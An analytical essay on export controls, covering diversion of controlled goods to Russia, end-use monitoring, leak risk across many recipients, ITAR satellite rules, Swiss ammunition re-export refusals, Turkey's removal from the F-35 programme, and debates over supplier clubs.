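- Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the next quarterly edition of the KSE study, report that the value of these imports has been down by more than half for an extended period.

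Much of the gap probably comes from the data. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so the 2026 studies rely on what its trading partners report. The United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail, and other governments have reasons to hide sales that could bring American sanctions. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method systematically undercounts, so the estimated fall of more than half is probably too large. In the 73% figure, a minor product counts as much as a major one.

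### Keeping hold of goods after they leave

The oldest defence against diversion is a promise about where the goods will go. In the 1980s, CoCom members had the buyer's government certify an import and later confirm that the goods had arrived. The buyer sometimes also had to sign an end-user certificate stating the intended use and promising not to send the goods to a forbidden country. These documents make it easier to punish someone who lies, but they do not reveal the lie, as in the case of Toshiba Machine, whose paperwork was in order.

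Re-export consent gives the seller's government a legal say over every later sale. While CoCom existed, only the United States claimed this power, which annoyed its allies. But Wrubel notes that a foreign product with no more than 20% controlled American parts could go to Western countries without an American re-export licence.

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item, even one with no American parts, if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For example, a Malaysian factory that uses American machines to make a processor of Malaysian design can sell it to a German carmaker without an American licence, but may need one to sell it to a Russian missile factory. The rule applies only to particular destinations, companies and uses, so it is itself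 recipient-based. BIS exempted countries that had adopted similar controls from its Russia rule.

This gives American law worldwide reach on paper, but in practice it works on companies that fear losing American machines, customers or banks. The threat to banks may be the most effective. India's sales to Russia of one group of priority electronics averaged between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023. In July 2024 an American Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling such deals. Monthly sales reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the warning worked. The effect on China is harder to see. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium that Russia paid Chinese sellers after President Biden authorised these bank sanctions in December 2023.

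None of these tools would have helped with Phalcon, which had no American content, or with the F-14s, which never left their approved user.

### Checking on the buyer

The State Department monitors the end use of commercial arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme, which includes checks before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. In fiscal year 2025 the department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before, according to a summary of its annual report by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable.

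The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to choose which applications to check, so the sample leans towards suspicious buyers. The quarter of checks with unfavourable results therefore cannot be taken as the share of American arms exports that are diverted. An unfavourable result also does not prove diversion. The most common cause, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. In 20 cases officials could not confirm the order or the delivery, in nine they could not confirm that the foreign company existed, and in five the storage was not secure. The checks can also miss diversion, because a check before shipment cannot catch a buyer who resells the goods two years later.

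The regional figures need even more care. South and Central Asia had the highest unfavourable rate, at 50%, up from 16.7% a year earlier. But the region accounted for only 4% of the new checks, or about 16, so a few unfavourable results could explain the jump.

When the US government sells weapons directly, the Pentagon monitors the most sensitive items more strictly. DSCA, the Pentagon agency for these sales, requires inventories by serial number and assessments of the buyer's storage sites. More staff can make this monitoring much more effective. The Intercept (2025) reports that early reviews found gaps in the tracking of weapons in Ukraine, and that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States expanded its monitoring.

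Follow-up after a failed check is weaker. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the State Department investigates buyers that break their agreements. State had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, but it could not show that it had decided whether most of the other known incidents met the legal test for reporting. It also did not share its findings with Pentagon staff in the countries concerned, who could have acted on them. Those staff told the auditors that they used "professional judgment" to decide what to pass on to State. In a separate audit of firearms exports, GAO found staffing gaps and possibly conflicting duties in the Commerce Department's monitoring.

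Risinger and Hilgenstock report that Ukrainian authorities regularly find controlled Western components in Russian weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* is therefore hard to accept when it credits the year's controls with "ensuring" that sensitive items did not reach parties of concern.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

A simple calculation shows what happens when a government adds countries to its trusted list. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a rate for any real ally. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, and that one recipient's leak has no bearing on another's. Each then has a 99% chance of getting through the year without one. For *n* recipients:

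chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Recipients | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years | Average wait for the first leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 34 years |
| 40 | 33% | 87% | 3 years |

The harm from leaks depends on what leaks. Suppose 40 recipients each hold 100 thermal cameras, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking all 100 to an excluded army that needs 2,000. The army would get 40 cameras a year on average, so it would need about fifty years to get enough. The seller can tolerate that, especially if inspectors find the leaks and stop further deliveries to the countries responsible.

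If the 40 recipients instead hold the design files for the camera, the army needs only one set, and it can make as many copies as it likes. The seller therefore loses all control at the first leak, which it should expect in about three years instead of 34. Cutting off the guilty recipient afterwards does not bring the files back. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, can be copied in the same way.

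The owner of a file can lose all control over it and still keep some advantage, because a thief who lacks the equipment or skill to use the file gains less from it than the owner does. Kongsberg's propeller software was easy to copy, but the Soviet Union also needed the milling machines and skilled people. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips over eighteen months to install the first four machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times.

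The assumption that leaks are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Excluded buyers look for the recipient most likely to leak, so that recipient matters more than the average one. If one of 40 recipients has a 20% risk and the rest have a 1% risk, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 46%, compared with 33% if all 40 have a 1% risk. Closing one route may also push buyers towards another, which raises the risk there.

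Recipients can also fail together, because a war or a jump in prices tempts traders in many countries at once, and a single procurement network may work through several of them. In the extreme case, all 40 recipients leak in the same year or none do. The yearly chance of a leak is then only 1%, which helps the owner of the design files. But if a leak did happen, all 4,000 cameras would arrive together, and the army would have all it needs. Within a single country, it is normal for controlled goods to be lost together, as when Iran's 79 fighters all changed hands at once.

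### What a leaky control still costs the buyer

Russia has kept its war going but has paid heavily for parts. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that from 2021 to 2024 Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by 87% on average for Russian buyers, but charged customers in other countries only 9% more for similar products. Fortune (2025), citing the same institute, reports that the value of China's ball bearing sales to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so Russia paid twice as much for each bearing.

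Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that the prices Russia paid for high-priority goods from countries without sanctions rose by 122%, after allowing for what the same suppliers charged other customers. A fixed budget therefore buys only 45% as many parts. Freight and insurance explain some of the increase, but Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the overall rise in Russia's import prices to sellers who raised their margins once Western competitors had left. Quality probably fell too, since before the invasion, goods from the sanctioning countries cost 78% more on average than the same types of goods from elsewhere.

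There is good evidence that Russia pays a mark-up for controlled goods, but its size is in dispute. Risinger and Hilgenstock give the largest estimate, finding that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Sanctions do not explain all of this, because Russia already paid more than others in 2021, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices has been below 50% for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on how one treats outliers and compares unlike goods. Even so, *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) also finds that prices rose, often drastically, for sanctioned goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions.

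Ito finds that China, India, Turkey and the Caspian states replaced about half of the EU's lost sales of sanctioned goods to Russia in 2022 and almost all of them in 2023. Russia therefore needed between one and two years to replace the value of what it had lost, though not always the quality. That was presumably a shorter delay than the controls' designers had hoped for. The controls seem to have hurt most where few countries make the product, as with advanced chips. By contrast, machine tools are the only group on the list that Russia now imports more of than before the war, and it pays China about four times the usual price for them.

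The mark-up and the risk of getting caught recur only if the buyer has to keep buying. A missile factory that needs new chips and bearings every month pays the mark-up every month, and each purchase gives investigators another chance to find the trader. Someone who steals a design pays and risks getting caught only once. Wrubel describes Soviet agents in the 1980s losing interest in finished products and going after the know-how to make them.

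## What recipient rules cost among allies

Allied buyers can usually get controlled goods lawfully and at a normal price. But if they need the supplier's government to agree before they use, move or resell the goods, they have to allow for the chance that it will refuse. Some therefore look for a supplier that does not impose this condition.

### The price of needing permission

Suppose a Dutch company orders a communications satellite for about $200 million. The manufacturer can build it with $3 million of American parts or with European equivalents that cost $5 million. With the American parts, the company needs Washington's consent to launch the satellite from a third country or to sell it later. If Washington refuses, the company must book another rocket and loses months of revenue, at a total cost of $80 million. A company that cares only about average cost will choose the European parts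 when

chance of refusal × loss from a refusal > extra price of the alternative

The European parts cost $2 million more, so the company switches once it puts the chance of refusal above 2.5%.

| Chance of refusal | American parts | Average loss from refusal | American total | European parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3m | $0.8m | $3.8m | $5m |
| 2.5% | $3m | $2m | $5m | $5m |
| 4% | $3m | $3.2m | $6.2m | $5m |

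This invented example shows why a supplier can lose a sale over a small risk. The buyer's possible loss depends on the value of the whole satellite, while the American firm earns money only on its parts. At a 4% risk, that firm would have to cut its price by 40%, to $1.8 million, to keep the order. The buyer also has to estimate the risk, and one well-publicised refusal can change that estimate. Armies have reason to be more cautious than companies, because a refusal may come during a war, when no other supplier can deliver in time.

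A government can reduce the problem by giving up control over the re-export of products that contain only a small share of its country's parts. For favoured countries, Switzerland generally asks for no promise about re-export if Swiss parts make up less than half of the finished product's manufacturing value, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026). Under ITAR, by contrast, a single cheap American part can bring a whole foreign satellite under American re-export rules.

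### Satellites and the ITAR-free label

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from the dual-use list to the Munitions List, as Congress had required, to keep China from using satellite technology to develop missiles. In practice the change barred American satellite components from China, even if they were only going there for launch on a Chinese rocket.

American manufacturers then lost a large part of the world market. Their average share fell from 83% before the change to 50% after it, according to The Space Review. A study cited in CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* found a drop from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The market was worth roughly $10 billion a year in 1999, and at that size the losses would be $3.3 billion and $2.2 billion a year. But the two starting figures differ by 20 points, so the sources are probably not measuring the same thing.

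It is also unclear how much of the fall the export rules caused. Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012) says they "drastically eroded" the American share. A more cautious report in Satellite Today (2000), published soon after the change, said that worldwide revenue from making satellites had dropped from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and that it might be impossible to say how much of the lost share was due to stricter controls. A slump like that could have reduced the American share alone if it hit America's usual customers hardest. But buyers already believed that American satellites were harder to buy than others. The Space Review describes the rules as a significant cause but not the only one, which seems right.

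The clearest effect was in China, where no satellite operator chose a satellite subject to American rules after 1999. Chinese operators bought European ones instead, so China still got satellites. The lost American sales were partly intended, since the rules were meant to keep American technology from China, and they should not count as a cost among allies.

European manufacturers responded by trying to design out controlled American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite. The company advertised it as containing no parts controlled under American arms law, so its owner could launch it on a Chinese rocket without American approval. In October 2011 a Long March rocket launched one for the French operator Eutelsat, as Connectivity Business News reported. But the State Department concluded that components from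 the American firm Aeroflex in the ITAR-free satellites were controlled under ITAR. Aeroflex settled the case in 2013, and the ITAR-free line ended.

The ITAR-free line got more attention than its sales justified. At one point SpaceNews counted two complete satellites and several sets of electronics sold for launch on Chinese rockets. These sales were far too few to explain a fall of 20 or 30 points in the American share. Most customers who left American manufacturers probably bought European satellites that still contained American parts, and left the paperwork to the European manufacturers.

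Some allies gained from the rules. The United States probably sent business to Arianespace, the European launch company, by keeping most Western satellites off Chinese rockets. Antonio Fabrizi, then in charge of launchers at the European Space Agency, called it "a paradox" that American rules had protected a European firm.

The United States took fifteen years to reverse most of the change. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, published by the Departments of Defense and State in April 2012, concluded that most communications satellites could come off the Munitions List. Congress then repealed the 1999 requirement in a law that President Obama signed in January 2013, and the new rules took effect in late 2014. They eased exports of satellite components to 36 countries, including much of Europe, but changed nothing for China. Roughly 150 other countries came under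 a licensing system that SpaceNews described as strict but not prohibitive. One component supplier found that many of its customers still preferred to avoid ITAR altogether.

Thales Alenia no longer seems to be trying to move away from American suppliers. In April 2026 it said that it spends more than $100 million a year in the United States and doesn't expect to reduce its American content soon, according to de Selding's *Thales Alenia Space*. It still considers American export rules a risk, but one it has learned to manage. The United States government has also continued to ease those rules. In October 2024 it published its first major changes to space export controls since 2014, two of which made it easier to work with allies, according to Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024).

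### Swiss ammunition for Ukraine

Germany bought Swiss-made ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft tanks decades before Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2022, Germany twice asked Switzerland for permission to give Ukraine 12,400 rounds to shoot down drones and cruise missiles. Switzerland refused both times and turned down similar requests from Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe*.

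The Swiss government cited a legal ban on arms exports and re-exports to countries at war, which parliament had voted for in late 2021, long after Germany bought the rounds. It also argued that a neutral state must treat both sides equally, so if it let Swiss arms into Ukraine it would have to offer Russia the same. Germany's vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, said he could not understand the decision.

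In this refusal, Switzerland treated Ukraine and Russia alike, and its neighbours objected because it would not distinguish between them. The refusal therefore did not come from a ranking of countries. The dispute arose because buyers needed Swiss consent, which a government can require of every buyer.

The Netherlands stopped buying Swiss weapons, and Germany excluded Swiss manufacturers from bidding for a large order. "Our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us", the Swiss lawmaker Brigitte Haeberli-Koller said during the debate on changing the law, according to ThePrint. The industry association Swissmem warned that some companies were moving production abroad to get round the rules.

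The trade figures suggest a smaller loss, at least at first. Swiss arms exports fell by 27% in 2023, or 258 million francs, but a 194 million franc contract to supply Qatar with air defences for the football World Cup had ended. If all of it counted towards the 2022 total, other exports fell by only about 8%. Exports fell another 5% in 2024. These figures may understate the damage. Arms orders take years to deliver, so a Swiss company that lost a German tender in 2023 might not see the gap in its exports until 2026. European military spending was also rising quickly at the time, which may have masked some of the loss.

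In December 2025 the Swiss parliament adopted a revised War Materiel Act that eased exports to 25 partner countries. In May 2026 the government added eleven more, which brought in the remaining EU members and Iceland. Opponents forced a referendum, and on 29 November 2026 voters approved the act with 54.3% in favour, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Hödl (2026), in *Referendum mit Abstand gewonnen*, put turnout at about 48%.

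Switzerland no longer always requires buyers to promise that they will ask before passing on its weapons, but the government can still demand the promise when neutrality, foreign policy or security requires it. A partner at war can also receive Swiss arms, but the Federal Council says it must not use them in that war. Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal (Keaten, 2026, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*). Because the act is not retroactive, the arms that European countries bought under the old rules still cannot go to Ukraine.

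Losing customers led Switzerland to change its law, but they may not come back at once. Before the vote, Germany's ambassador said there was still "no guarantee" that his country could freely dispose of Swiss-made weapons. He had reason to doubt it. Swissmem's *Security requires industrial capabilities* (2026), which argued for the reform, reassured voters that the government could still refuse exports on security, foreign policy or neutrality grounds. In 2026 the government also stopped approving new arms exports to the United States, one of the 36 partners, because of the war in Iran, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government suspends arms exports to US*.

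### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the F-35 fighter programme in 2002 as a partner. It planned to buy 100 of the aircraft, and its companies did an estimated 6–7% of the industrial work. From early 2017 American officials warned that Turkey could have the F-35 or Russia's S-400 air defence system but not both. Turkey received the S-400 in July 2019, and the United States removed Turkey from the programme within days.

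Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said Turkey could not operate the S-400, which she called "a Russian intelligence collection platform", near places where F-35s were based and repaired, according to the US Department of Defense's *U.S. Begins Process of ‘Unwinding’ Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019). The United States feared that the S-400's operators would learn to detect the stealth aircraft. The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called that claim baseless and said the Americans had never answered Turkey's proposal for a working group with NATO.

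Lord put the American cost of moving the work to other suppliers at $500 million to $600 million, and the Turkish loss at more than $9 billion in future work. FlightGlobal's *USA officially boots Turkey from F-35 programme* gives a projection of up to $12 billion for the Turkish loss. The American and Turkish figures are not comparable, because the American one is money spent and the Turkish one is projected revenue over decades, before any costs. Turkish companies had actually been assigned just over $1 billion in work.

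The American figure is also incomplete. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, Turkish companies supplied 1,005 parts, some of which nobody else made. The programme was already short of parts, with monthly shortages rising from 875 to more than 8,000 in the year to July 2019. The Pentagon therefore kept accepting Turkish parts for aircraft due for delivery through 2022, and an official warned that parts from the new suppliers could cost more. Turkey's 100 aircraft would have been worth $7.3 billion at the $73 million that GAO gives for an F-35A in the latest contract. But Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, expected no trouble finding other buyers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lockheed*, so most of those sales were probably delayed or made to other customers, not lost.

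Turkey was slow to find alternatives to the F-35. It ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons after its attempt to buy up to 40 met resistance, mainly from Germany. The United States approved the sale of 40 new F-16s in 2024, but that sale has made little progress. Turkey is also developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, but has had difficulty securing engines for it. *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) concludes that the F-35 would still be very attractive to the Turkish air force.

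American pressure on Turkey to give up the S-400 may now be close to working. In July 2026 President Trump said he would lift the sanctions imposed in 2020 over the system (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to get rid of it and would then get F-35s. Turkey's defence minister reportedly wants to settle the matter before 2027.

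Turkey still has the S-400s, however, and the State Department says its position has not changed, because a law passed for fiscal year 2020 bars the F-35 sale while Turkey has them. American officials would have to verify the transfer, certify it to Congress and wait again, and no country has publicly agreed to take the missiles. Even if Turkey gives them up, for more than seven years NATO will have had a member with Russian air defences and without the fighters it had planned to fly. Satam (2026), in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*, notes that restoring Turkey's place could also affect its military balance with Greece, another ally, which is buying its own F-35s.

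Israel and Australia changed their export laws, which Turkey has not done so far. Israel did so under American pressure over the Harpy drone, and Australia did so to qualify for the AUKUS exemption. Both depended heavily on American weapons and could tell fairly well what Washington wanted.

### Friendly countries without the top rank

A partner that can buy some American weapons but not the best ones has to decide how long to wait before buying elsewhere. Some Gulf states bought large Chinese drones after Washington refused to sell them American ones. Turkey bought a Russian air defence system. The Yetkin Report (2019) says the Obama administration had refused to sell Turkey the American Patriot system on the terms that President Trump offered at a summit in Osaka, a few weeks before the Russian missiles arrived. The Pentagon stresses that the United States offered Patriots and that Turkey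 did not listen. Both accounts may be accurate, since an offer has much less influence once a buyer has chosen another supplier. Turkey may also have wanted to show its independence from Washington, in which case better terms would not have changed its mind.

The United Arab Emirates has wanted the F-35 for years but has received neither the aircraft nor a final refusal. Some unconfirmed reports say it will take Turkey's S-400s. The law that keeps the F-35 from Turkey while it has the S-400 applies only to Turkey. But the Pentagon's reason for the rule, that operating the F-35 near Russian radars could reveal how to detect it, would also apply in the Emirates. An Emirati official considering the missiles therefore has to guess whether accepting them would help a US ally solve a problem or end the Emirates' own chance of getting the F-35.

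### What makes permission expensive

Conditions that change after the sale do the most damage, because the buyer cannot allow for them in the price. Germany could not have known in the 1980s or 1990s how a 2021 Swiss law would treat its ammunition. It now has to allow for similar changes to anything else it buys from Switzerland. The 1999 American satellite rules likewise changed the terms for a whole industry at once. Turkey, by contrast, had more than two years' warning before the missiles arrived. Removing Turkey was still costly, but it gave other F-35 buyers little reason to fear that Washington would remove them without notice.

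Uncertainty about a country's rank has a similar effect. A country can buy elsewhere at once if it expects a refusal, or make plans if it expects approval, but the Emirates can do neither with much confidence. Cyprus also cannot rely on American arms for long-term plans while the State Department suspends its proscribed status only a year at a time.

Refusals without reasons should also harm relations between allies, because the buyer cannot tell whether its next request will fail too. These cases don't test that well, because Switzerland and the United States both gave reasons. But the Swiss case shows that an explanation is not enough. Switzerland told Germany that neutrality required the refusal, which meant it would probably refuse again in the next war. American officials had at least told Turkey beforehand how to stay in the F-35 programme, but when they removed it, they declined to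 say whether it could ever return, Breaking Defense reported. Turkey got a clearer condition only from the later law, which bars the sale for as long as Turkey has the S-400.

The effect of recipient rules on a supplier depends as much on its size as on how it treats its buyers. Over 2021–25 the United States supplied 42% of the world's arms exports, while Switzerland ranked 20th, according to SIPRI figures that Keaten reports. Germany could replace Swiss ammunition far more easily than Turkey could replace the American F-35. Turkey's alternatives also required another government's consent, and Germany resisted the Eurofighter sale. A buyer that leaves one supplier to avoid its export rules often finds that the next one has rules too, which protects large suppliers from some of the consequences of their own.

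Size protects a supplier less when its product is a small part of something larger. Even if an American firm makes the best valve, a European satellite manufacturer can often accept the second-best if that frees the whole satellite from American control. Exempting small components, as Switzerland does for its partners, would save such sales. But the American government would then lose control over where the finished product goes, so the exemption suits ordinary valves much better than the few parts an adversary could not get any other way.

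## Whether supplier clubs may choose their customers

Germany and Turkey objected to particular refusals, but many developing countries object to the supplier clubs themselves, in which a few dozen governments decide what everyone else may buy. In 2021 the UN General Assembly asked every government for its views on such restrictions. The UN published the replies in *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), which contains the fullest official statements of the arguments for and against the clubs.

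### The charge

The complaint predates China's interest in it. According to China's reply, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has protested against "undue restrictions" at every summit since 1998. Cuba wrote that control arrangements should be open to all states, and that a product's possible military use should not by itself hinder trade in it. Cuba prefers to allow imports of dual-use goods and verify afterwards that their use is peaceful.

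The objection to who writes the rules is the easiest to document. China argues that exporters, importers and users should negotiate controls together. They cannot do so in the Wassenaar Arrangement, because one of the published factors for admission is whether a state produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, according to its Secretariat. A country that only buys such goods therefore has a weak claim to join the body that decides which of them need a licence.

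The clubs' members also keep for themselves what they deny to others. The MTCR, for example, does not limit the missiles its members build for their own use. China adds that "certain States" use non-proliferation as a pretext for suppressing foreign governments and organisations. Its reply cites company blacklists, controls on unlisted goods, visa refusals for researchers, and blocked technology transfers in fields including semiconductors and artificial intelligence. It accuses these states of trying to turn the existing regimes into a new CoCom.

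China is poorly placed to make this complaint. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, says it draws on all four regimes' control lists, and accepts that export control is a sovereign right. It has also singled out the United States for strict controls on drone exports. But the complaint can still be sound even if China does the same thing, and Cuba's version does not depend on China's record.

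### Four votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly's first resolution under that title, which China proposed in 2021, called for control arrangements "open to participation by all States". It also said these arrangements should not restrict technology that developing countries need for peaceful purposes. The Assembly passed a second resolution in December 2022, a third in 2024 and a fourth in December 2026. None of them is legally binding.

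| Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Support grew by 27 votes between these two dates, while the number of opponents did not change and abstentions fell by only eight. Nineteen more states voted in 2024 than in 2021, when the vote was held on Christmas Eve. Much of the gain therefore probably came from countries that missed the first vote, though some states may have changed sides in ways that cancel out in the totals.

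The text also became easier to support. In the 2024 version, the UN General Assembly said control arrangements should be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which Wassenaar's members could say theirs already is. The Assembly now opposes only "undue" restrictions on developing countries' access. Other passages became stronger. The Assembly called the restrictions "increasing", criticised attempts to impose unilateral measures through the regimes, and suggested guiding principles as a possible next step.

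The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the latest version of China's resolution on peaceful uses of science and technology in October 2026. The Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning then said it urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, 万 and 曹 (2026) quote another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying it had again passed by a large majority. Guo linked the resolution to the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries as AI advances, and condemned the building of a technological "iron curtain".

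The resolutions rest on an "inalienable right" of all states to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The language comes from Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where it covers nuclear energy and is part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises for their own fields. The resolutions extend the right to all technology and to every state, regardless of what it has given up in return. World trade law does restrict export bans, but it has a security exception that governments read broadly. The charge therefore has good legal support for nuclear, chemical and biological trade, but much less for advanced chips.

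### The defence, step by step

The United States replied that China's resolution addressed "a problem that does not exist". It said that export controls affect 1% or less of world trade and that governments have refused only a single-digit percentage of licence applications over the decades. Australia, which chairs the Australia Group, said there was no evidence that cooperation in any regime had ever led to the refusal of a peaceful export.

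The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024) answers that the 1% is the most advanced equipment, and that most of the refused applications come from developing countries. It offers no figures for the second claim, but the claim could be true even if the overall refusal rate is low. Suppose exporters file 1,000 applications, 900 of them for sales to allies, and officials refuse none of those 900 but 50 of the other 100. The overall refusal rate is 5%, while the rate for the complaining countries is 50%. The true gap may be smaller, because allies often need no licence and so account for fewer applications. It may also be larger, because many buyers who expect a refusal never ask their supplier to apply.

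Australia's claim is hard to test because governments refuse a sale when they doubt that its purpose is peaceful, so by their own account they have never refused a peaceful sale.

The more basic defence is that no state has a right to another's weapons. Under Wassenaar's founding text, members respect every state's right to acquire the means to defend itself, but no particular government has to sell. This defence is convincing for a single supplier but less so for a club, because a buyer refused by one supplier can normally try the next, and the clubs exist partly to stop that. The United States has replied that they keep would-be proliferators from being able to "shop around". If every maker of a product refuses together, ownership alone is a weak justification, and the members need to say what danger they are preventing. Ownership also cannot explain why a government should control other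 people's goods, such as the Phalcon radar, which Washington stopped Israel from selling to China even though it contained no protected American technology.

A better argument is that a supplier is partly responsible for harm it could have foreseen. Few people would defend a government that sold chemical precursors to Iraq in 1984 after learning that Iraq was using chemical weapons. But this argument applies equally to foreseeable harm done by allies. The United States also cites Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have effective export controls. That resolution is mainly meant to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors, so it supports having controls but provides little basis for ranking governments.

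The defence's last step is that trust is a relevant difference between buyers. Australia warns that if the regimes had to admit everyone, including states that want weapons of mass destruction, members would stop sharing intelligence. With less information, licensing officers would refuse more exports. Wassenaar's experience with Russia's veto makes this warning plausible. The warning is a good reason to discuss suspicious buyers in private, but a much weaker reason to keep the grounds for a new list entry secret.

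Australia also says that the Australia Group "does not discriminate between Group and non-Group member countries". National officials can discriminate even if the Group's common rules may not. Some of BIS's country groups largely follow club membership, so belonging to a club affects what a country can buy from the United States.

### The exception for India

Members formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which Australia's reply attributes only to "a country" that surprised the world. In 1992 the Group began requiring buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection, except for the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. India had never signed the treaty and would not accept the condition, and in 1998 it tested more weapons.

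On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Group exempted India from the condition. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to agree. In return, India separated its civil and military facilities and opened the civil ones, eventually including 14 of its 22 reactors, to inspectors. It also reaffirmed its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and promised to follow the Group's export guidelines.

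Supporters could argue that inspectors would see more of India's programme, and that India had been careful about exporting nuclear technology. Critics replied that imported fuel for the civil reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. They also asked what countries such as Brazil and South Africa had gained by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, if a country that stayed out could have both nuclear weapons and nuclear trade.

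Pakistan, also a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, asked for similar treatment and did not get it. There was a good reason to treat it differently, because the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But the Group's decision named India and did not set out conditions under which other countries could qualify. India's commitments were specific enough to serve as general criteria, and by applying them only to India, the members made an arguable decision look like a favour.

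When India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, China objected that members should belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its reply to the UN, China urges the export control regimes to admit "all interested and eligible States", and the word "eligible" still allows that objection.

### Three grounds for ranking buyers

When governments call a buyer a trusted partner, they may mean any of three things. The buyer may be aligned with the supplier, as a treaty ally is. It may have handled the weapons it already has responsibly. Or it may have good safeguards, meaning laws, inspectors and locked storage that keep goods from being stolen or diverted. The United States rates Britain well on all three criteria and North Korea on none, so the choice of criterion doesn't matter in such extreme cases.

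| Buyer | Alignment with the United States | Conduct | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India in 2008 | A growing partner, without a defence treaty | Had tested nuclear weapons outside the NPT; careful about nuclear exports | Inspectors in some reactors only |
| Turkey in 2019 | NATO ally | Bought a Russian air defence system against American warnings | The Pentagon feared that Russia would learn how to detect the F-35 |
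| Saudi Arabia in the Yemen war | Close partner for decades | Accused of repeated unlawful air strikes | Could keep bombs secure until its aircraft dropped them |

Saudi Arabia shows the difference most clearly. It led a coalition that began bombing Yemen in March 2015, using largely American and British aircraft and munitions. In October 2016 a coalition strike on a funeral hall in Sanaa killed about 140 people, and in August 2018 another hit a school bus and killed dozens of children. The coalition admitted mistakes in both cases. End-use monitoring is designed to find goods in the wrong hands, so it would not flag a bomb that stayed with the approved air force until it was dropped.

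Alignment is the weakest of the three grounds to offer an excluded buyer. A government may reasonably prefer to arm its allies, since they may fight beside it, but that reason concerns the supplier's interests. A refused country can improve its conduct or its export laws, but to become an ally it would have to change its foreign policy, and even that might not be enough. Current alignment is also a poor guide to future alignment. The F-14s that the United States sold to Iran under the Shah passed to a hostile government after the 1979 revolution.

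### The Yemen cases in court

British policy during the war included a test of the buyer's conduct. Under criteria shared with the EU, the government had to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk that the buyer might use the weapons in a serious violation of the laws of war. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, argued in court that the strikes in Yemen had made that risk clear.

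The High Court rejected the claim in 2017. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal found the government's process irrational because ministers had made no attempt to decide whether past Saudi strikes had broken the law. The court did not rule that the strikes were unlawful or that the sales must end. The government stopped granting new licences for weapons that might be used in Yemen and reviewed the strikes. In July 2020 it concluded that any violations had been "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing. The campaigners sued again, and the High Court dismissed that case in June 2023 after hearing part of the evidence in secret.

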